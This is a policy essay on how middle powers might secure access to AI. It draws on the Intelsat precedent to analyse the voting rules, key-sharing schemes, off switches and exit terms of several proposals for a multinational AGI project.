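Chatham House describes four routes to what it calls sovereign AI, meaning enough control over the technology to use it in the national interest. It accepts that none gives full independence.

- **Specialise.** A country concentrates on one or two parts of the supply chain and tries to become indispensable there. This is affordable and can earn money even if it never produces political leverage. But the country has to guess which parts will still matter in ten years.
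- **Align.** A country commits itself to American or Chinese technology in return for good terms. The United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project. Alignment brings the best models soonest, but the June order still covered Emirati users.
- **Share.** Several countries pool money, computing power and rules, as the EU does. They can afford more together, and a larger power finds it harder to isolate any one of them. Decisions are slower, and members quarrel over who benefits.
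- **Hedge.** A country mixes suppliers and builds its own systems for the most sensitive uses. Japan combines American chips and cloud services with Japanese-language models. This makes it easier to switch, but it needs skilled staff and careful contracts.

Countries can combine these routes. Brookings in effect proposes a mix of specialising and sharing, arguing that middle powers should concentrate on hospitals, electricity grids, railways, ports and defence maintenance. Buyers in these fields may care more about who operates a system, and under whose laws, than about its price. That would put China's cheap robots and controllers at a disadvantage, and American companies do not yet dominate these fields. Governments could commit part of their existing purchasing to the new systems, giving companies customers before they reach commercial scale.

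Middle powers could instead accept that the best models will be foreign and concentrate on using them well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), also published by the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that they should secure durable access through contracts, technical arrangements and institutions, and then lead the world in adapting AI to their governments and economies. If Ding is right that countries gain most by spreading a technology widely, a country could do very well this way. It would also have more to lose from a cutoff, as in the last row of the bargaining table, so the strategy depends on how reliable the guarantee of access is.

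### What programmes had achieved by late 2026

The EU has the largest public programme, but its progress has been slow. In February 2025 it announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres, or gigafactories. The EU budget is to provide about half of the public money in the July 2026 tender for these centres. Brookings does not expect the first to operate until about mid-2028.

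South Korea has achieved more so far. Its government supports several competing groups of companies that build general-purpose models. Epoch AI's list of notable models includes four Korean models from the first half of 2026, the same pace as the previous year, which had eight in total. Brookings still ranks them below the best American and Chinese systems.

Japan's Noetra project plans a model that handles several kinds of data, due around fiscal year 2028, and one designed for robots, due around 2030. Those dates are realistic for industrial engineering, but they will not help an ally that loses access next year.

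Britain's Sovereign AI unit has up to £500 million and works like a venture capital fund. Liu reports that it has invested in Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI. Isomorphic grew out of DeepMind and belongs to the same American group as Google, so the investment may help British science more than British independence. Canada has committed C$2 billion to computing power and supports Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models. According to outside estimates used by Schwab and colleagues, neither Cohere nor France's Mistral has trained a model with enough computing power for it to count as a frontier model under California law.

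### Objections, and the case for a fallback

Much of this spending may be wasteful. If a ministry can download a Chinese open-weight model that is a few months behind the best, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea seem to have little reason to each pay to build something similar. Brookings largely accepts this objection and recommends adapting an existing open model wherever that is cheap and secure.

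The spending gap also keeps weaker allies from matching the United States. Brookings estimates that a serious joint effort in industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. Dependence on American chips is another obstacle. Leicht told Reed (2026) that anyone building a frontier model outside the United States would also need American coding agents, at least at first, and that Washington could restrict both.

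These are strong arguments against trying to catch up, but a fallback only has to keep hospitals, tax offices and power companies running if access ends. It does not have to match the best American model. Running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, and an export ban does not remove chips that an ally has already installed. Brookings suggests that allies jointly buy reserves of chips and make sure they can move their work between providers.

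But a fallback has to work in practice. An ally that runs a Chinese model on Amazon's servers still depends on an American company. It needs its own servers or a non-American provider, staff who have rehearsed the switch, and software that works with both the American model and its replacement. Chatham House recommends reserving money and agreeing terms with alternative suppliers in advance. The ally would need a separate plan for cyber defence, where open models lag further behind.

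Washington may see all this as desertion. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported in August 2026, which warned that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording was broad enough to cover a project among allies. It is not known whether the department sent it. Leicht warns that the United States could also respond with tariffs or limits on intelligence cooperation, including over Ukraine.

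An ally can reduce this risk by using more American AI while it builds its fallback. In the bargaining example, suppose wider use raises the total to 26 and the fallback raises what the ally would have alone to 8. The ally then gets 12 and the United States gets 14, up from 13 at the start. Each would lose 4 if they split, so both have more reason to stay together than before. Britain's bomb helped it regain American cooperation, which is some evidence that a fallback need not drive allies apart.

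Open models give allies less protection if they fall behind frontier models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that an alternative to the American and Chinese systems, built on open models and varied hardware, is viable only if middle powers agree on common standards for buying it. It also warns that the United States could gain unprecedented leverage if frontier models get far ahead of open ones. An open model would still keep basic services running, but it would be worth much less in a negotiation. Allies would then have to rely on what they can withhold or try to build a frontier model together.

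## Shared ownership and votes: Intelsat and plans for a joint AI project

Allies that built a frontier model together would each own part of it, which would make it harder for a single government to cut them off. But they would have to agree on who pays, who decides and what happens if the strongest member tries to keep the technology for itself. Several plans for a joint AI project draw on Intelsat to address these questions. The United States and its allies created Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites.

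### Why Washington shared its satellites

The United States could have built the Intelsat system alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why the country chose not to. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first man into space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success in a field where America led. His administration also hoped to win goodwill in poorer countries. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own satellites, but most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so it had little reason to serve anyone else.

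In August 1962 Congress provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to set up a global system with other countries. The Europeans thought about threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc instead. The US government insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight. The governments reached an interim agreement in August 1964.

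Each member received a quota, a percentage based on estimates of its telephone traffic. It paid that share of the costs, initially put at $200 million, and owned the same share of the satellites. Members could use inventions from the jointly financed work royalty-free, but only for the shared system. COMSAT, which held the American quota and was the largest owner, also managed the project day to day.

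### Who could block what in 1964

Each member's votes equaled its quota. The table shows the votes at the start and after the largest dilution the agreement allowed.

| Member or group | Votes in 1964 | Votes if newcomers took all they could |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European members together | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 3.1 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 2.3 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 1.7 |
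| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex, in UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives 61.0%. The difference matters because newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, shrinking every original member's share to 83% of what it had been. The American share would then fall from 61.0% to 50.6%, still a majority, whereas a share of 60.1% would have fallen to 49.9%.

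Most decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself, although members holding at least 8.5 of the other votes had to attend. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and launches, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in all.

The United States could block these decisions, since the other members had only 39 votes between them. A united Europe could also block them, because the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 69.5. But if a deadlock over the first global system lasted 60 days, the number of votes the United States needed from other members to decide on satellite type, budgets, contracts and launches fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the United States could then overrule a united Europe, but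 only if all three supported it.

The agreement kept these margins fixed while the members' shares shrank, which gradually weakened the Europeans. If newcomers took their full 17%, the United States could pass any protected decision with only the newcomers' support. European influence would then depend on persuading some of the newcomers, many of which were poorer countries that Washington was courting.

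Most decisions were unanimous, according to Forethought. The voting rules may have encouraged members to compromise, or smaller members may have seen little point in resisting.

### The renegotiation that Washington promised

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The agreement called for a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969 and a conference within three months of the report. The permanent arrangements were to give all members a chance to help shape policy. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal later. American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

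The promise gave the allies less protection than it seemed to. The interim agreement would stay in force until a new one replaced it, so Washington could keep its majority by letting the talks drag on. The talks opened in February 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. It could not take effect until two thirds of the members, holding two thirds of the quotas, had joined, so the United States could have blocked it with the more than half of the quotas it still held.

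The new terms, set out in the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), limited any one member to 40% of the votes on the board, however much it used the satellites. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. On a board of 20, 17 governors could therefore outvote the United States. It had lost its majority and now needed three other governors to block a decision. COMSAT gave up managing the system after a transition that ended in 1979.

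By then the United States had most of what it wanted. Intelsat had reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing, and its satellites were the type Washington preferred. The United States also kept control of launches. It would launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat, a demand that helped persuade the Europeans in 1973 to develop their own rocket, Ariane. Allies with votes in a joint AI project could face the same problem if Washington still controlled the supply of chips.

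Intelsat is good evidence that a technological leader can share ownership and later give up its majority as promised. But the promise was fairly easy to keep because the American lead was shrinking and the armed forces had their own satellites. Competition from regional systems and undersea cables later made Intelsat less important, and it became a private company in 2001.

The leader in AI might be even further ahead by the time of renegotiation. Forethought accepts that the United States would be less willing to trade later influence for early control if its dominance were growing. Renewal dates made renegotiation more likely in the treaty data, but they help a weaker ally only if it still has something to bargain with when they arrive.

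### Forethought's plan for nine founders

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) adapts the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts. The plan is unfinished, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. It includes a draft treaty, which makes it easier to test than most proposals of this kind.

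The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project, starting at 10²⁷ computing operations. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought wants this near-monopoly so that the project can slow down or pause for a few months at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it.

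The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy 23%. The remaining 10% would go to countries "in good standing". These countries would not have to join, but they would have to refrain from large training runs of their own and from attacking members.

Founders would invest in proportion to their ownership. If the project cost $1 trillion, investors bought their full 23% and the 10% set aside for other countries brought in no money, the United States would pay about $578 billion. The other eight founders would pay about $167 billion in total, or an average of $21 billion each, which most of them could afford over several years.

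Half of the 10% would be divided equally among the countries in good standing and half according to population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of the world's people would own about 0.076% of the project. A yearly profit of $1 trillion would bring it about $760 million, or roughly $9 per person. That is little compensation for giving up frontier AI, so most governments would need other reasons to accept the plan. Its other benefits include cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty.

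Sharing benefits of this kind differs from sharing power, because a country can receive money or use a model without any say over what the project builds next. Some benefits are also much easier to withdraw than others. The project could cut off a country's access to a model overnight, but it could hardly take back money the country had already spent or chips it had installed.

### What the votes would do

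Most decisions in Forethought's plan need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include releasing a model's weights, deploying a model and setting the values it should follow. Under the draft treaty, choosing the company and changing the treaty are also major decisions.

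Any four founders could block a major decision, because the other five would be too few to pass it. New Zealand, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, for example, could do so together even if they owned only a few per cent of the project. The United States could block one alone, since everyone else together would have at most 48% of the votes.

| Rules | American votes | Can the US decide alone? | Can the US block alone? | Who else can block? |
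|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat in 1964, protected decisions | 61% | No | Yes | A united Europe, though on some matters only for 60 days |
| Intelsat from 1973, important decisions | At most 40% | No | No, it needs three other governors | Any four governors with more than a third of the votes |
| Forethought's plan, major decisions | 52% | No | Yes | Any four founders |

The two-thirds voting requirement might protect the allies much less than it appears. Companies that bought shares would get no votes, and many shares would be unsold at the start. If the project counted only shares that carry votes, Washington alone would have two thirds of the votes until other countries held more than 26 points. The other founders' 15 points and the 10 set aside for countries in good standing total 25, which is too few.

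If all 100 points counted instead, the nine founders together would have 67, just above two thirds. A single founder of average size could then block a decision until outside countries had bought shares. A treaty would need to specify which method applies.

The allies' main protection is therefore the rule that six founders must agree, but the draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight in an unfinished document, but as written, the draft might allow Washington to make every major decision alone.

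Neither list of major decisions includes the start of a new training run or the budget, which Intelsat protected in 1964. The project would have to follow a safety policy that members had approved by a two-thirds vote, but if that policy were vague, the United States could decide by itself how fast the project should move.

### Keys, copies and off switches

Forethought's plan combines votes with other safeguards to stop the United States from taking over the project. Half of the computing power would be in the other founding countries. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights so that unlocking them would require the agreement of six founders.

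A standard technique called secret sharing would make this possible. The project would hide the decryption key in a curve whose equation has six unknown numbers, and give each founder one point on the curve. Any six founders could combine their points to work out the equation and recover the key. Five points are consistent with every possible key, so five founders working together would learn nothing about the key.

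Washington would have no special key under this rule. Six of its allies could unlock the model without Washington and run it on computers in their own countries, even though they could never win a major vote against the United States. That would give them a good fallback if the United States left or cut them off, but it also gives Washington a reason to refuse the plan.

The encryption protects weights in storage much better than weights in use. The weights have to be decrypted for the model to answer questions, and the US government has physical control of the machines when the model runs in an American data centre. Some processors keep data encrypted in memory, but researchers with physical access have repeatedly broken such protections. If American officials could copy the weights from a running machine, they would not need the divided key.

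Even without a copy of the model, the United States could train a replacement. Suppose the original run took 100 days on all of the project's computers. The half on American soil could repeat it in about 200 days, or sooner with help from private data centres. American engineers would know which methods had worked and could train the new model on saved answers from the old one. Divided custody would therefore delay a determined host for months at most.

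A delay of a few months could still deter Washington if China was close behind, because the United States would lose that much of its lead over its main rival. The delay would also give the allies time to respond, for instance by withholding chip-making equipment. Custody would restrain Washington less if the United States was far ahead of everyone outside the project, because the delay would then matter less.

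The off switches could let the allies respond more quickly. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, including those in the United States. NATO's dual control of nuclear weapons let an ally block a launch from its own territory, but not one from the United States.

Forethought does not settle whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one leader could, each switch would be a target for hackers and a tool for blackmail. If each country's switch had a 1% chance of being misused in a given year, nine independent switches would have about a 9% chance of at least one misuse that year. Requiring several leaders to act together would reduce this risk, but it would also slow the response to an American takeover. A government that controls a building can eventually find and disconnect a switch inside it, so the allies would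 have to act before American technicians disconnected the switches.

### A project without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project that excludes both the United States and China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts the paper, whose thirty or so contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The paper calls the members "bridge powers", countries that have considerable AI talent and computing power but could not stay at the frontier alone. Without such a project, it argues, these countries must either depend on American or Chinese models or fall behind.

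The members would pool computing power, researchers and data in a few shared centres. They might contribute money, equipment or staff and receive licences to use the resulting models in return. The paper does not propose a voting rule, but it recommends that member governments oversee the project while appointed leaders run it, so that those leaders can act without waiting for every government to agree.

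Computing power is the main difficulty. According to figures for October 2025 cited in the blueprint, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the rest of the G7 had 79,000. If every chip worked on the same task and did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the American chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 27 days. The rest of the G7 would need about a year.

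Abecassis and colleagues reply that the project would not have to match American spending. They forecast that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computers for it about $21 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. They also want the project to focus on new methods and on reliability, which hospitals and banks may value more than the highest test scores. China's success partly supports this reply, because its best open-weight models are only months behind even though it has far fewer chips than the United States. But by the same figures, China has almost three times as much computing power as the G7 without the United States.

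The blueprint counts on five of the EU's planned gigafactories by 2027, but even the first is unlikely to open by then. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates how many the project could recruit, since it includes people born in Canada or France who have settled in California.

Open-weight models are an obvious alternative. The blueprint argues that governments may stop companies from publishing the most dangerous models and that some licences forbid military use. The best Chinese models faced no such restrictions as of December 2026. If that changed, a country without its own project would have little time to start one.

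Leaving out the United States would remove its vote over the project, but members would still depend largely on American processors, whose export Washington could restrict. The project would be most useful as a shared fallback. The blueprint sensibly points out that members would gain trained engineers and computing centres even if their model never reached the frontier.

### A project that Washington runs

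In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a partnership between the United States, democratic allies and the leading AI companies. Unlike Forethought, he includes Taiwan. The partners would start with a pilot project, buy the next generation of chips together and expand if the pilot went well. Later they might bring the remaining private and national projects into the partnership.

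Belfield thinks Washington would be unlikely to accept votes it could lose. He expects it to make decisions after informing or consulting its partners, and to keep the main computers in the United States. Allies could use the finished model over a secure connection, or an approved organisation in each country could hold a copy.

The allies would have influence because they could complain and, if that failed, leave. Belfield argues that the United States would have to keep most of them reasonably satisfied because it needs their money, talent and parts of the chip supply chain. They might even threaten to start a rival project, though he doubts Japan or South Korea would risk losing American military protection.

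Leaving would be expensive, because an ally could not take its share of the American computers with it. Belfield compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, which had the same weakness. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from that programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkey had invested more than $1 billion. Washington had a serious security reason, since the Russian radar might have helped Moscow study the aircraft. But Turkey had no vote on the decision, and the aircraft it had ordered stayed in the United States. An ally in Belfield's project could protect itself better by insisting on its own copy of the model before paying.

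### Buying shares instead of signing a treaty

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in the company or companies leading AGI development, rather than set up a new international body. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on risks from advanced AI, says the existing system already roughly resembles this model. His plan would add promises from the host government not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company would also put some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its promises.

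Bostrom trusts property rights more than a new treaty because courts and investors have long experience defending property rights. Wide ownership would also give influential people in many countries a personal reason to resist a government takeover. Investors who no longer liked the arrangement could sell their shares, a much easier exit than any of the other plans offers.

However, owning shares does not necessarily bring control. Bostrom gives an example in which shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes each. If a company's founders held 1% of its shares, each with a thousand votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but existing owners would have little reason to give theirs up.

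A shareholding would not have protected an ally from the June 2026 order either. Bostrom's proposal lets the host government stop a company from selling a product that the government considers unsafe. Even if a British pension fund had owned a tenth of Anthropic, British users would have lost access to Fable.

The table compares the four plans.

| Plan | Members | Who decides | What members receive | How they leave |
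|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Nine founders; other countries and companies can buy in | Votes by ownership, with extra rules for major decisions | Profits, frontier chips and influence | The draft treaty sets no terms |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Countries other than the US and China | Leaders appointed and overseen by members | Licences to use the models | For founders to negotiate |
| Belfield | US, democratic allies and companies | Washington, after consultation | Access to models, with the US benefiting most | By withdrawing, without the American computers |
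| Bostrom | Investors anywhere | Shareholders and boards, under the host's laws | Dividends and a rise in share value | By selling their shares |

### Why the leader would join

Forethought expects other founders to offer Washington money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Money is the weakest of these incentives, because American companies already spend heavily on AI. Researchers and chip-making equipment would be harder to replace.

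Forethought also lists threats that other countries could make, from closing their markets to cyberattacks and even war. It concedes that many of these are far outside what governments would consider today, but argues that governments might act very differently if they believed AGI was close and that they would otherwise lose all influence. That is possible, but a US government that also believed AGI was close would value sole control much more, so the prospect of AGI raises both sides' demands and doesn't clearly make agreement easier.

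The plans that would suit Washington best give its allies the least. Belfield would let Washington keep every final decision, and Bostrom asks mainly for promises to investors. Forethought's plan would give Washington a veto and a majority on ordinary matters, but Washington would have to accept foreign-held keys and switches. An American president might well accept the shared costs but refuse the switches, and the allies would have to decide whether the votes were still worth paying for.

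The United States showed little interest in joint ownership in 2026. Pax Silica gave its members no share in any model, and the Genesis Mission began with American partners only. The draft State Department letter's warning against "duplicative initiatives" could easily apply to a project like the one in the Oxford blueprint. These examples suggest that Washington preferred allies as customers and suppliers rather than co-owners, though none was a response to the four plans.

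Allied governments were also spending mainly on their own programmes. The European Union's tender for large computing centres comes closest to the blueprint, since it pools public money from many countries. But it finances computers and does not create a common owner for a frontier model.

### Theft and delay

A project with nine founding governments would have more employees, buildings and officials for spies to target. Belfield takes this risk seriously and cites the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs. He proposes keeping the computers in the United States and having American security agencies protect them. Staff would need intrusive background checks and might have to work in sealed rooms without their own phones. He admits that these measures would slow research and make recruitment harder.

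Forethought and Bostrom prefer spreading data centres across several countries because it makes an American takeover harder. This also gives foreign spies more places to attack. The founders could reduce that risk by keeping the strongest models in a few well-guarded sites, at least one of them outside the United States. This would preserve some protection against the host without giving every member its own copy.

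Bostrom's main objection to treaty organisations is that negotiating one could take years. He also doubts that an international body could compete with private companies. Forethought points out that Intelsat needed only two years from the American law to the interim agreement, because few countries took part and they postponed the hardest questions. Two years is quick for a treaty, but that and the four years it took to replace the interim terms are slow for AI, where the best open-weight models match the frontier within months.

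Governments could save time by starting with a contract instead of a treaty. Belfield's pilot project would let them buy chips and train one model before settling who controls the next one. But an ally that has already paid for the pilot would have less leverage in those later talks, which is the hold-up problem. It would need to secure its share of the first model and its right to leave before it pays.

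### China inside or outside

Forethought's plan would invite China to join, but not as a founder. It would also leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan has some reason to distrust such an arrangement, because its government left Intelsat in December 1976 and China joined the following August.

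To join the project, China would have to stop its largest independent training runs and accept an organisation in which the United States had most of the votes. China's models are only about three months behind the best public American ones, so it would be giving up a great deal. If it refused, the project would lose much of the extra time that is supposed to justify a monopoly, because with a three-month lead it could pause for only about three months before China caught up.

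Belfield considers joint development with China neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that an allied project would still frighten Beijing less than an American one, because Washington could not easily plan a surprise attack secretly with so many partners involved. The project could also show China edited versions of its safety tests. His argument is plausible, but Beijing might see a group of American allies with a joint monopoly as a larger threat.

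Bostrom would let Chinese investors buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% of a company for any one country. A government that profits from a company has less reason to sabotage it. But China could lose those shares in a crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. So Beijing would probably not treat shares under American jurisdiction as a substitute for its own AI.

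### If a member stops being a democracy

A single project that controlled the most capable AI would tempt anyone who wanted to rule without opposition. Forethought lists the concentration of power among its main worries and accepts that regulated private companies would spread power more widely than a joint project would. But it argues that a coalition is safer than a national project because each government would demand protection against the others and few democratic leaders want to be dictators.

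The second argument works much better for a group of equals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each founder has an independent 5% chance of ceasing to be a democracy within ten years. The chance that four or more do so is less than 0.1%. But the United States alone still has a 5% chance, and it would have a majority on ordinary decisions and half of the computers. If it ceased to be a democracy, the coalition would depend on the keys and switches, which a determined host might bypass.

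The chance that at least one of the nine stops being a democracy is about 37%, so the treaty should have a rule for it. An authoritarian government in one of the smaller countries could not control the project, but it could leak secrets or threaten to use its switch. Forethought's draft says that the model must not be loyal to any one country or person, which would help if engineers could reliably train the model this way and check that the training worked. The draft does not say how members could suspend a founder. They would probably have to treat suspension as a major decision, which would let the United States veto its own suspension.

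Intelsat's 1971 agreement had a stronger rule, which let its assembly expel any member that had broken its obligations, even the largest. Each country had one vote, and expulsion took two thirds of those voting. The founders of an AI project could copy this rule and require each member to maintain free elections and independent courts. The United States would then have to accept that its allies could expel it, even though half of the project's computers would be on American soil.
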